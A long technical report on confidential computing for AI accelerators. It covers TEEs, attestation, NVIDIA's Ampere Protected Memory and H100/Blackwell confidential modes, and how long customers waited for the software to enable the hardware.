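# Trusted Execution on AI Accelerators: Whether Software Can Enable the Hardware Support

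## Trusted execution, and what "enabled by software" can mean

AI accelerators are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of machine learning, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies often rent them from a cloud provider, so the model and its data are on a machine that somebody else owns and administers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator and system software cannot access. Confidential computing means processing data inside a TEE. Server processors from Intel and AMD have had TEEs for some years, but TEEs are newer in accelerators. NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU with one, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025).

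A firmware or driver update costs little compared with a new chip, so it matters whether an update could give the same protection to accelerators already in data centres. That depends on which parts of a TEE are circuits, which are code, and who can change the code.

### What the operator of a rented server can read

Suppose a company has trained a model to summarise medical records and rents a server with one GPU to run it. The provider's hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical server, gives the company a virtual machine and attaches the GPU to it. The company encrypts its disks and network connections, which protects the model's weights and the records in storage and on the way to the server. But the processor and the GPU compute on decrypted data, which the provider can access in several ways.

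A provider can read the memory of the virtual machines on its servers without restriction, as the French cybersecurity agency notes in ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). The GPU is just as exposed. Gu and colleagues describe how a host administrator can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory through address windows on PCIe, the bus that connects the card to the processor. Someone in the machine room could instead use a bus analyser, which Nertney and Mandakolathur mention in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). This is ordinary test equipment that sits between host and card and records the traffic. A dishonest administrator could copy the weights, read the patients' records, or secretly replace the model.

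With TEEs active in both the processor and the GPU, the same administrator gets much less.

| Place | Ordinary server | Server with processor and GPU TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the company's virtual machine | Everything, in plaintext | Ciphertext |
| PCIe link | Weights, records, answers, commands | Ciphertext, plus some unencrypted metadata |
| GPU memory | Weights and records, open to reading and changing | No access |
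| GPU control registers | Open to reading and changing | A small set that stays open for managing the card |
| Remote-management channel | Full access to the card | Basic health readings |

The usual definition of a TEE comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers. Its *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE as an environment that provides some level of assurance that outsiders cannot view data in use, alter that data, or alter the code. Outsiders include the hypervisor, the host's operating system, its administrators and the owner of the hardware. The assurances against alteration matter too, because a hospital that relies on a summary needs to know that the intended model wrote it. Keeping the code secret is optional. The company's weights count as data, so the definition covers them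 if the company sends them in only after the protected environment is running.

### Why a confidential processor does not cover the GPU

On the processor side, this works through a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the hypervisor. Each machine has its own temporary key, which an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller uses to encrypt everything sent to the memory chips. Other devices in the server cannot access that private memory.

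This causes little trouble for disks and network cards, because software in the virtual machine encrypts the data and leaves it in a shared buffer, and the device only has to move the ciphertext. A GPU, however, has to multiply the actual weights and inputs, so the plaintext must end up in the GPU's own memory, across a bus that the host controls. A processor TEE by itself can therefore protect the records only until the GPU starts to use them.

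The GPU therefore needs protections of its own, and the two protected areas need a safe way to exchange data. One method passes only encrypted data through a bounce buffer in shared, unprotected memory. The driver in the virtual machine encrypts the data, the GPU fetches and decrypts it, and results return the same way. A newer method, TEE-I/O, lets an attested device exchange data directly with the confidential virtual machine over an encrypted link. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the processor and the GPU must both support TEE-I/O, and that any switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through.

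Wang, Huang and colleagues survey 51 accelerator TEE designs in *SoK* and count 42 that rely on a processor TEE. NVIDIA's needs one because its GPUs take their commands from a driver and runtime on the host, and whoever controls that software controls the computation. In *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) describe a prototype, built at Microsoft and Graphcore, that does not need a processor TEE. The compiler for Graphcore's accelerator, the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), fixes every data transfer in advance. The customer can therefore compile and encrypt the whole job on its own premises, and the rented host only relays ciphertext.

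### Attestation

Encrypted memory would be worth little to the company if the provider could simply claim that the protections were on. Attestation is a signed report by which a chip proves its identity and the firmware and settings it is running. A widely used vocabulary for it comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes the Internet's technical specifications. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* distinguishes the Attester, which produces evidence about itself, from the Verifier, which appraises the evidence, and the Relying Party, which acts on the result. In the example the GPU is the attester and the company is the relying party. The exchange that the Consortium gives as an illustration runs like this, with one last step that ANSSI adds:

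1. The verifier opens a secure channel and sends a fresh challenge.
2. The chip's root of trust collects measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware and settings.
3. The root of trust signs the measurements and the challenge together, with a key that no other chip holds.
4. The verifier checks the signature, checks that the challenge is the one it sent (so that an old report will not do), and compares the measurements with reference values it considers good.
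5. Only then does the company release the key that decrypts its weights.

The root of trust is the on-chip component whose correctness everything else relies on, and it normally holds a key fixed at manufacture. A stranger can trust the chip's signature because the manufacturer vouches for the chip's public key through a chain of certificates. Gu and colleagues found that the verifier for NVIDIA's GPUs replaces the topmost certificate with its own copy, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one.

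ANSSI says the evidence must cover both the chip and the workload. A report that proves only that a genuine chip is present does not show what is running on it, and an attacker could obtain such a report from a machine with a genuine chip and use it to pass off an unprotected machine as protected. In 2025 the agency also found that customers could not check the full start-up sequence of a confidential virtual machine on any current cloud offering, because the providers supply the first code that runs and often do not release it for review.

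### What a TEE leaves out

Trusted execution does not guarantee availability. The provider can cut the power or the network at any time, and no chip can prevent that. The company would lose its service, but its secrets would stay protected because a reset destroys the temporary keys.

Side channels are harder to rule out. A side channel is a physical or timing trace of a computation that reveals the data being processed. The Consortium's example is a common cryptographic routine that goes through a secret number bit by bit, doing one operation for each 0 and two for each 1. An observer who measures the processor's power draw can work out the number, and even the total running time narrows the possibilities. The routine's author can fix this by adding a dummy operation for each 0. No such fix covers every program, so the Consortium spreads the responsibility over chip makers, library authors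 and application developers. Chip makers can at least close the easiest channels. For example, NVIDIA disables its GPUs' performance counters in confidential mode, the setting in which the GPU starts with its TEE protections active.

Vendors and the Consortium exclude from scope invasive attacks, in which someone opens the chip package and probes the circuits. Gu and colleagues add that on a modern GPU, with its memory stacked inside the same package, the attempt would quite likely destroy the chip. That memory holds plaintext, so the protection depends partly on how hard it is to reach. Sources disagree about cheaper physical attacks. The Consortium and NVIDIA count tapping a bus as in scope, while ANSSI says hardware vendors exclude physical attacks altogether. Semiconductor Engineering's *Confidential Computing To Secure AI Workloads* cites two bus-level attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and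 Battering RAM, as proof that secrets can leak this way.

Finally, the customer still has to trust the manufacturer, which signs the firmware and vouches for the keys, because the customer cannot check the manufacturer from outside.

The Consortium claims only that a TEE should make the operator's route to the data "not an economically or logically viable attack", and it concedes that states and some academic laboratories may weigh this differently. ANSSI considers the technology too weak against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and recommends it as an additional layer on infrastructure the customer already has reason to trust. The two positions are close. A TEE protects well against a curious employee, an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, or another tenant on the same machine, but it only makes an attack more expensive for a provider that sets out to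 steal from a particular customer.

### The least hardware that will do

Wang and colleagues find that accelerators with security support add an encryption module, an attestation module and a security controller. The Graphcore prototype is useful for checking what these involve in practice, because its designers added them to an existing commercial design and described each one.

The first is a device key guarded by a root of trust. If software installed the key after the chip was in service, whoever ran that software could keep a copy and sign convincing reports for a GPU with no protections, or for a program imitating a GPU. In the Graphcore design, the root of trust generates a random secret the first time it powers up, stores it, and permanently blocks all later code from accessing it, so even the manufacturer never sees it. That root of trust was a separate microcontroller on the circuit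 board. This worked, but it left the wiring between the two chips open to tapping, so the designers recommend moving the root of trust onto the accelerator. The CHIPS Alliance publishes Caliptra, an open specification for an on-chip root of trust.

The accelerator must also control access to its own memory. A GPU has many engines that read and write memory, and the protection fails if any of them can copy data out of the protected region unencrypted. Gu and colleagues report that on NVIDIA's hardware, a compute engine that has accessed protected memory cannot access any other memory, and transfers are left to copy engines that encrypt the data on its way out. The problem is simpler on the IPU, where one TEE occupies the whole chip.

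The accelerator also needs a way to shut the host out. Graphcore's chip does this with a trusted mode, in which only the root of trust and a control microcontroller on the board can access the configuration registers and memory. The chip can leave this mode only through a reset. Ordinary resets left the memory contents in place, which would have exposed one user's weights to the next, so the designers extended the reset to wipe memory and keys.

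Last, the chip needs encryption that keeps up with its links. The IPU has four encryption engines, two in each direction, and each handles 16 gigabytes a second, which matches the speed of its PCIe connection. They run AES-GCM, a cipher mode that both hides data and exposes tampering. This is the one item with an obvious software substitute, because an accelerator's compute cores can run encryption code themselves, as they do in several of the academic designs in Wang and colleagues' survey. The cores then have less time to run the model.

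All of this took less than 1% of the IPU's silicon and did not change the compute cores, so the hardware support is a small addition if made at the design stage.

### Who can change what

The circuits and fused keys are fixed when the chip leaves the factory. Firmware runs on top of them. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) defines firmware as software that provides low-level control for a device's hardware. A modern accelerator runs only signed firmware, which carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. At startup, a small program in read-only memory verifies the next piece of code before starting it, that piece verifies the one after, and so on until the accelerator is running.

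Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA bundles some of its GPU firmware with driver releases, and the GPU checks the firmware's signature when the driver loads it. A seemingly routine driver update may therefore change what the chip can do. The owner still chooses whether to install it. TechTarget, reporting on the US guidelines for firmware, describes the same arrangement, in which the manufacturer authenticates an update and the owner authorises it.

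Parties other than NVIDIA control the drivers and settings. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver, the company in the example chooses the driver version inside its own virtual machine, and the provider decides which mode the GPU starts in.

The signature check stops a hostile provider from loading firmware that leaks the weights, and without it the TEE could not protect them from the provider. But the check also stops a well-meaning provider, or a university group that has found unused encryption circuits on an old accelerator, from loading its own firmware to use those circuits.

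Updates can repair a TEE as well as extend it. In the Graphcore design, the chip derives its reporting key partly from a fingerprint of the firmware, so patched firmware gets a new key and the flawed version cannot produce reports that appear to come from the patched one. An update cannot fix a flaw in the read-only code.

### Four cases

"Enabled by software" can therefore describe quite different situations.

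A chip is *switchable* when the circuits, the signed firmware and the driver all exist and the operator can turn the TEE on. NVIDIA's design stores the setting in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and a change takes effect at the next reset. A company renting the GPU cannot change the setting but can check it through attestation. NVIDIA also requires the server to have a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, the two makers' technologies for confidential virtual machines, so an operator with older processors may own a switchable GPU but be unable to use its TEE.

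In a *dormant* chip, the hardware is complete but the vendor has released no firmware that drives it. Only the vendor can make it switchable, and it may never do so; TechTarget notes that some vendors do not issue updates that add functions. It is also hard for outsiders to confirm that a chip is dormant. NVIDIA does not document its security engines in detail, so Gu and colleagues had to infer what they do by intercepting their traffic with the driver, even though the product was already on sale with the feature. For a chip whose circuits have never been used, most of the evidence will be the vendor's own statements.

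*Partial* chips have some of the hardware, and software can give only some of the protection. For instance, firmware might keep data secret without guaranteeing that nobody has tampered with the computation. Wang and colleagues recommend that cloud providers using commercial accelerators build the protection on the processor's side, where they can add it with software patches. This keeps a compromised operating system away from the accelerator, but if the accelerator cannot decrypt, plaintext still crosses the link. A few research designs insert a separate security controller between host and accelerator, which changes the server but cannot add the hardware missing from the chip itself.

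If an accelerator lacks the hardware a TEE needs, the TEE is *absent*, and only a new chip can provide it. This is the case for an accelerator that has no protected device key or one whose memory the host can always access.

A GPU can also lose the ability to pass attestation. A verifier for NVIDIA's GPUs checks the certificate chain against the company's online revocation service, and a GPU with a revoked certificate fails attestation regardless of the mode the operator has chosen.

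Which case a chip falls under can also depend on how many chips a job needs and who the attacker is. Graphcore's prototype encrypted traffic between the accelerator and the host but had no encryption engines on the links between accelerators. It therefore protected a model that fitted on one IPU from someone tapping the PCIe bus, but a model spread over two IPUs sent data between them unencrypted.

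## What NVIDIA's engineers report building into the chips

*Creating the First Confidential GPUs* (Dhanuskodi, Guha and colleagues, 2023), written by seven NVIDIA engineers, describes two attempts to give a GPU a TEE. For Ampere, the generation that includes the A100, NVIDIA's engineers wrote new firmware for circuits the chips already had. For Hopper, the next generation, whose data-centre GPU is the H100, they added circuits. The Ampere work is a rare direct test of how much protection firmware can add to finished chips.

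### Ampere: new firmware for a video feature

To play a protected film, a GPU has to decrypt and decode the frames, which leaves plaintext frames in its memory where somebody could copy them. NVIDIA's GPUs keep these frames in a *video protected region*. A GPU contains many engines, which are units specialised for jobs such as computing, copying or driving a display. Any engine that reads from the video protected region faults if it then tries to write outside that region. The only exception is a secured display engine, which sends the frames to the monitor.

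Model weights need similar protection. A few people at NVIDIA asked whether the video region, or something like it, could protect a computation, and concluded that Ampere had the parts for a partial confidential mode. New firmware could set aside a region of GPU memory for computing and give the display engine's role to a security microcontroller called SEC2. Only SEC2 could read from the region and write outside it, encrypting everything it wrote out. Any other engine that tried to do this would fault. NVIDIA called this Ampere Protected Memory (APM) so that nobody would mistake it for full confidential computing.

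Microsoft worked with NVIDIA on the feature, and its researchers describe how a session worked in *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud*. The GPU started in the new mode, SEC2 signed a report on the GPU's firmware, and the driver checked the report. The driver and SEC2 then agreed on a session key. For each transfer, the driver encrypted the data and put it in shared memory. SEC2 then decrypted the data and copied it into the protected region, where GPU programs could use the plaintext freely. Microsoft offered this on Azure as a private preview, in virtual machines with up to four A100s.

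APM kept data secret but not code, and it protected neither from alteration. On a GPU with APM, the company from the medical-records example could have hidden the records and weights from its provider, but the provider could still have read the company's GPU programs or changed what ran so that the summaries came out wrong.

### Why the firmware stopped there

Dhanuskodi and colleagues state these limits without explaining the reasons for them. The video rule and the list of circuits that NVIDIA later added to Hopper largely explain them.

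The video rule was designed to prevent copying, so it only controls what leaves the region and does not stop anyone from changing what an engine is told to do. According to Microsoft, APM admitted only authenticated, encrypted traffic to the region, so a forged data transfer would presumably have failed. But the host also controls a GPU through its registers, and for Hopper NVIDIA had to develop a new hardware feature to keep the host away from the dangerous ones. Firmware can only change the settings that the circuits offer, so it cannot add a check to a path that was built without one.

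The engineers do not explain why SEC2 could not have decrypted the customer's programs as well as the data. Even if it had, a host with access to the registers could have interfered with how those programs ran, so encryption would have kept the code secret without ensuring its integrity.

Firmware also cannot supply a root of trust. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* says the code that anchors a GPU's trust must be immutable and hardwired into read-only memory. Ampere had some of this hardware. SEC2 starts from its own read-only code, and Microsoft describes a hardware root of trust with an identity that NVIDIA installed at manufacture. But a roadmap slide in Nertney's *The Developer's View to Secure an Application and Data on NVIDIA H100* (2023) lists only an external root of trust for the A100, and puts the on-chip version and attested boot in the H100. *Hopper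 Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) rates the A100's attestation as partial. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because Microsoft and *Hopper Confidential Computing* both describe at least some attestation on Ampere, while Nertney's slide lists none before the H100.

The server was also incomplete. Microsoft's researchers describe a driver running inside a processor TEE, but Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud show that the Azure preview used a Trusted Launch virtual machine, which checks and records what it boots but is not the confidential virtual machine Azure later paired with the H100.

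| | A100 with APM | H100 in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of data on the GPU | Yes | Yes |
| Secrecy of GPU programs | No | Yes |
| Protection against alteration | No | Yes, for data and programs |
| Part that encrypts transfers on the GPU | SEC2 microcontroller | Copy engines with their own encryption circuits |
| Root of trust | External, according to Nertney | On the chip |
| GPU attestation | Partial | Full |
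| Virtual machine in Microsoft's offering | Trusted Launch | Confidential, on AMD SEV-SNP |

The A100 is therefore a partial case, and even that depended on NVIDIA, because the GPU accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA. A reply in a thread on the company's forum, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, calls APM "more of a proof-of-concept" on the way to Hopper.

### The circuits Hopper added

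The engineers requested the hardware for full confidential computing late in the H100's development, and the chip teams still managed to include it. The engineers don't say how much silicon it took, but adding it that late would be consistent with a small change, like the additions Vaswani and colleagues describe for Graphcore.

In confidential mode, the H100 configures most of its memory as a *compute protected region*, and the hardware blocks outside access to it. Compute engines work inside this region and, according to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, cannot read or write anywhere else. The ban on reading, which goes further than the video rule, prevents an engine from computing on something the host planted in unprotected memory. A small part of GPU memory stays unprotected and accessible from outside, so the driver uses it only for encrypted material such as command buffers.

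On Hopper, the copy engines, also called DMA (direct memory access) engines, carry data across the region's boundary. They are the only engines open to user programs that can reach outside the region, and their circuits encrypt everything they write there using AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. On Ampere, a general-purpose microcontroller had to handle every transfer.

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains how the cipher guards against an attacker who records the traffic. The sender encrypts each message with a key and a 96-bit number called an initialisation vector, which changes every time so that an eavesdropper cannot recognise repeated messages by their ciphertext. The sender also attaches a tag computed from the ciphertext and the key, and the receiver recomputes it and rejects the message if the two differ. The receiver keeps its own count of the initialisation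 vectors and ignores any that arrives with the message. If an attacker resends a recorded message, it fails because the receiver's count has moved on. Reusing a vector with the same key would weaken the cipher, so NVIDIA's software replaces the key before the 2^96 − 1 vectors run out.

The secure copy channels are circuits, so their number is fixed. This limits a system to 18 simultaneous CUDA contexts, according to NVIDIA's release notes for Hopper confidential computing. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, and a context is roughly one program's session on the GPU.

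Two firewalls restrict access over the links. The PCIe firewall stops the processor from accessing the protected region and most of the GPU's registers. The NVLink firewall stops neighbouring GPUs from accessing the region over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct high-speed link between GPUs.

The chip can't simply block the host from the GPU's registers, because the provider still has to manage the card, for example to reset it. The host normally controls a GPU through BAR0, a window of addresses that maps onto those registers. NVIDIA added a circuit, the *BAR0 decoupler*, that gives the host access to enough registers to manage the card but none that could compromise the secrecy or integrity of the customer's workload. Nertney adds that confidential mode also disables JTAG, a standard port for debugging electronics, which would otherwise be a way around the decoupler.

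Each H100 also has its own key pair for attestation. NVIDIA burns the private key into fuses on the chip and keeps the public key so that it can issue a certificate. According to Nertney, it destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture. This guarantee is weaker than the Graphcore prototype's because customers must trust that NVIDIA destroyed the copies. The prototype's root of trust generated its own secret, so the manufacturer never had it.

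The last major addition is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the root of trust on the chip. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how it changed the startup process. On Ampere, the driver on the host had to extract several pieces of firmware and coordinate the GPU's microcontrollers as each checked the next. On Hopper, the FSP starts from its own read-only code as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the host, and finishes its own secure start before the driver loads. The driver then sends the FSP one message with the location and signature of the next piece of firmware, which the FSP verifies before starting. This firmware verifies and loads the software that runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), the microcontroller that the driver talks to from then on.

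Sources differ on which of these parts were new. *Unlocking the potential of Privacy-Preserving AI with Azure Confidential Computing*, a post by a Microsoft employee (antdl, 2023), calls both the FSP and the GSP new microcontrollers, but the Linux documentation shows that Ampere also has a GSP. According to a respondent in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, some H100 boards have a separate security chip that starts before the FSP and checks its firmware, and the FSP's own read-only code then checks that firmware again.

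An update cannot add any of these circuits to an A100. The circuits on the H100 still needed new software, which NVIDIA lists as secure firmware and microcode, new paths in the CUDA driver, and procedures for verifying attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing*, the firmware on the first production boards already supported every confidential-computing feature, but the features could not be used until NVIDIA released the driver software.

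### Turning the mode on

The provider sets the mode, and the provider is also the party that the customer wants protection from. The sequence has to work even if the provider cheats. These are the steps as Dhanuskodi and colleagues, Nertney, and Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe them:

1. The provider sets a control bit in the board's EEPROM, the memory chip that stores the mode. It can do this from the host or through the server's remote-management controller.
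2. The host resets the GPU, because the mode cannot change while the GPU is running.
3. A lock blocks access to GPU memory while the firmware erases the memory, the registers and any old keys. Without the lock, somebody could reset the GPU and quickly read what the last customer left behind.
4. The firmware configures the firewalls and only then opens the PCIe connection. Throughout this start-up, each piece of firmware runs only after a signature check, and the GPU records a fingerprint of what it loaded.
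5. The driver, inside the customer's confidential virtual machine, contacts the GPU using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard by which devices prove their identity and agree on keys. The two sides use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each sends a public value and both can compute the same secret from them, while an eavesdropper who has seen both values cannot.
6. The customer's software collects the attestation report and the GPU's certificate and has them verified.
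7. If the verification succeeds, the software sets the GPU's ready state to on. CUDA programs cannot run before this.

A provider that flips the control bit while a customer's model is running cannot then read the model from memory, because the reset that applies the change erases the memory before the host can access it again. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, this erasure happens at every reset, whatever the old and new modes.

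The GPU also allows only one SPDM session per reset. If a second driver could open a new session, the first customer's data might still be in place. NVIDIA's driver normally shuts down when no program is using the GPU, which would destroy the session keys, so customers have to run a background program, `nvidia-persistenced`, that keeps the driver loaded. After the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU stays locked until the next reset.

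The control setting has a third value besides on and off, called DevTools. It lets developers measure their programs' performance, which full confidential mode prevents by disabling the performance counters. In DevTools mode, the driver encrypts and stages data as it does with protection on, so a customer's software behaves the same way, but the GPU's protections are off. (Nertney's white paper describes DevTools as full protection except for the paths that the developer tools need, but NVIDIA's blog and Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe the protections as disabled.) A dishonest provider could start the GPU in DevTools mode without telling the customer, but the attestation report records which of the three modes the GPU is in, so a customer who reads the report will notice.

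### What the report contains and who checks it

The GPU measures selected high-value registers, along with evidence that the configuration for confidential mode finished as expected. An ideal attestation report would cover the GPU's entire state, including every register and all of its memory, but Dhanuskodi and colleagues rejected this as impractical because there is too much state and NVIDIA would have to predict the correct value of all of it.

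The GPU has hardware storage for up to 64 measurements. Firmware can extend a stored measurement but cannot overwrite it, so malicious code that starts late cannot erase the trace of what ran before. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list what the measurements cover:

- fuses set at manufacture, including those for debugging access and for confidential computing itself
- the signatures of firmware loaded from the board and of microcode loaded with the driver
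- the state of the PCIe firewall and the debugging interfaces after start-up
- settings that the driver and GPU software make while the GPU is running

If NVIDIA enables confidential computing by fuse, a chip can have all the circuits for it and still leave the factory with the feature disabled, and a later software release might not be able to enable it.

A verifier compares the measurements with a *reference integrity manifest*, a signed list of expected values that NVIDIA publishes with every release of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. The driver and the VBIOS have separate release schedules, so the verifier fetches a manifest for each. Attestation fails if a driver version has no manifest, which gives NVIDIA further control over which software can run in confidential mode.

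The customer can choose between two verifiers. The local verifier is an open-source program that runs inside the customer's virtual machine, but it still contacts NVIDIA to get the manifests and check whether the company has revoked any certificate. The engineers acknowledge that the virtual machine has to trust this program implicitly, and that it will not scale well as more GPU models gain the feature. The other verifier is the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which the company operates. Nertney describes the exchange with this service, which follows the usual pattern of challenge, signed report and comparison. The challenge is a random number of at least 128 bits. The GPU signs its report with an attestation key that it derives afresh at each full reset, and the fused identity key certifies that key. The service rejects any challenge it has already processed for the same GPU, and returns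 its result as a signed token.

The customer's software checks the token and then applies its own policy before letting the GPU into the protected environment. The policy check matters because the service can pass a report with some measurements that differ from the manifest, if the service's policy treats the difference as known and acceptable.

### How data crosses the gap

The processor blocks the GPU from reading a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the driver must move all data through a bounce buffer. When a program copies data to the GPU, the driver encrypts it on the processor with the session key and writes the ciphertext to memory pages that the virtual machine has marked as shared. A GPU copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks its tag, decrypts it, and writes the plaintext into the compute protected region. When results return, the copy engine encrypts them and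 the driver decrypts them.

The hypervisor can read the shared pages, but they contain only ciphertext. If it overwrites them, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails with an error. The H100 protects commands and GPU programs in transit in a similar way, so it covers the code that APM left exposed.

NVIDIA presents confidential mode as invisible to existing applications, and it mostly is. The exceptions arise because the processor doesn't let the GPU access a program's memory directly. Programs often reserve *pinned* memory, which a GPU can normally read directly and quickly. In confidential mode, the driver silently replaces these direct reads with encrypted copying, so the program works but runs slower. A CUDA function that registers a program's ordinary memory for direct GPU access returns an error. The processor's share of the encryption work also limits transfer speed.

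Two H100s that share a job also use a bounce buffer in the 2023 design. The source GPU's copy engine encrypts the data and sends it over NVLink into the destination GPU's unprotected memory, and the destination's copy engine decrypts it into protected memory. The driver gives both GPUs a shared key. The designers encrypted this traffic because they treated NVLink as untrusted, like PCIe.

### Plaintext in the GPU's own memory

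Once the data has arrived, it stays in plaintext in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where the firewalls control who can read it.

Dhanuskodi and colleagues justify this by arguing that the wires between the chip and its memory run inside the package, where the attacker they have in mind cannot easily reach with common physical tools such as interposers, which sit between two components and record what passes. A threat table in Nertney's slides shows the limit of this reasoning. It lists interposers on PCIe as covered, but not interposers on HBM, which are labeled hypothetical. It also lists the permanent device key as protected against physical side channels such as power draw, but not session keys.

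The other reason for leaving HBM unencrypted is speed. GPU programs read the model's weights at every step, and *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding model weights in GPU memory, argues that encrypting HBM would add prohibitive overhead to each access. NVIDIA's engineers report that computing speed and memory bandwidth are the same in confidential mode as in normal mode, because the compute engines run unencrypted code on unencrypted data. Software could not easily add the encryption later, because encrypting at HBM's speed would need circuits between the chip and its memory.

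### How far the engineers' account can be trusted

NVIDIA's engineers know things about its chips that outsiders can't find out, such as when they requested a feature and what they reused. Their statements about Ampere are especially credible because they go against NVIDIA's commercial interest. NVIDIA was selling A100s and had good reason to present APM as confidential computing, but its engineers wrote that APM did not protect the integrity of code or data.

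Statements about what a new product will do deserve more caution. Nertney warned in his 2023 white paper that early releases might not support all of its claims, and advised developers to use only representative data and code. Some of the claims did change. In 2023 NVIDIA described encrypted NVLink transfers between H100s, and a confidential mode for a single GPU divided among several customers. By August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed only modes that give whole GPUs to one virtual machine. Protected PCIe, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for Hopper chips such as the H100, leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts it.

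The engineers' account also cannot rule out gaps in the firewalls and filters. Someone has to try to get through them, and NVIDIA makes this hard. When a developer asked in the forum thread *About CE and SEC2* how the copy engines and SEC2 share the encryption work, the company replied that these are silicon components it does not document further. Gu and colleagues still managed to trace data using the partly plaintext metadata around encrypted messages.

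Attestation does not fill this gap, because it checks NVIDIA's chip against NVIDIA's own reference values. A passing report is good evidence that the provider has not tampered with the GPU or started it in the wrong mode, but not that the firmware NVIDIA signed does what its engineers intended.

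## What release records show about the delay between chip and software

A chip with every circuit that a TEE needs gives its owner no protection without the vendor's driver and firmware. NVIDIA's release notes list the driver and firmware versions and the modes that the company supports with them. Comparing these notes with the dates when the chips went on sale shows how long customers waited for the software.

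The delay in the table runs from a chip's first sales to general availability, when NVIDIA supports a feature for ordinary use and not only as a preview.

| Product | On sale | Protection available | Delay | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one GPU | Late 2022 | Preview July 2023, general availability February 2024 | 14 to 16 months | Dormant, then switchable |
| H100, eight GPUs | Late 2022 | April 2025 | 28 to 30 months | Dormant, then partial |
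| B200, one GPU | About the start of 2025 | August 2025 | About 7 months | Dormant, then switchable |
| B200, up to eight GPUs | About the start of 2025 | By January 2026 | About 12 months | Dormant, then switchable |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack | Before January 2026 | Announced October 2026, no software version named | At least 9 months | Partial once released |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | Due in the second half of 2026 | No software version named | Unknown | Dormant until NVIDIA releases the software |
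| DGX Spark | Already on sale | Not supported | None to measure | Absent, as far as an owner can tell |

### The H100

The H100 reached the market in late 2022, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. Edgeless, which sells confidential-computing software, dates the first software support for the chip's TEE to July 2023, when NVIDIA released version 12.2 of its CUDA Toolkit. NVIDIA ran that first release as a private preview through LaunchPad, its service for trying out hardware. So customers could not use the chip's TEE for the first seven to nine months.

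NVIDIA's documents suggest three different months for general availability. In release notes dated February 2024, NVIDIA (2024) announced the formal release of the features with driver 550.54.15 and the CUDA 12.4 toolkit. The version histories of the white paper on the H100's confidential mode and Nertney's *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (2026) date the general-access editions to 23 and 22 February 2024, respectively. But *Confidential Compute*, NVIDIA's list of its blog posts, dates the post on CUDA 12.4 to 6 March and the announcement of general access to 25 April.

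February is the best date for the release, because three technical documents give that month and the blog posts came later. Some customers may have had to wait until early March for the toolkit. Measuring to the April announcement instead would make the delay two months longer.

The first general release was also incomplete. Developers could profile their programs but not debug them, and the software could not replace an encryption key while a virtual machine was running. Nertney's white paper had described automatic key replacement as part of the design. To get new keys, the customer had to shut down the virtual machine and start it again. NVIDIA warned that someone with privileged access to the server could record the encrypted traffic and try to break it. Such an attacker has more material to work with when one key encrypts more data.

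Later releases filled some of these gaps on chips that customers already had. By August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) was advising users to rotate keys often "in supported modes", and its list of exceptions implies that only single Hopper GPUs had gained key rotation. The same release added support for several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU. Before that, NVIDIA supported no configuration in which the owner of an eight-GPU Hopper server could rent the GPUs to eight separate confidential customers.

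The GPU's ready state should turn on only after attestation, but it is already on when a GPU starts in DevTools mode. NVIDIA listed this as a known issue in February 2024 and again in August 2025. Attestation would have failed in this mode, but a customer who skipped it and took the ready state as proof of full confidential mode could run a model on a GPU whose performance counters were open. An attacker could use those counters to infer what the GPU was doing.

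### Eight Hopper GPUs in one virtual machine

Many large models do not fit on one GPU. In February 2024 NVIDIA allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine and warned that assigning more would produce undefined behaviour. Customers with larger models had to wait for Protected PCIe, a mode for NVIDIA's eight-GPU HGX servers.

The provider assigns all eight GPUs to a single confidential virtual machine, along with the four NVSwitches that route NVLink traffic between the GPUs. The driver and the GPUs still encrypt everything that crosses PCIe and pass it through a bounce buffer. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches, so the customer can check them before sending any data.

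However, the GPUs exchange data in plaintext. NVIDIA says in its announcement of the mode that it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. Its 2023 design for Hopper encrypted this traffic using the copy engines. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a developer describes that method's overhead as huge. According to the reply, Blackwell has cryptographic hardware for NVLink that runs at or near the full speed of the link.

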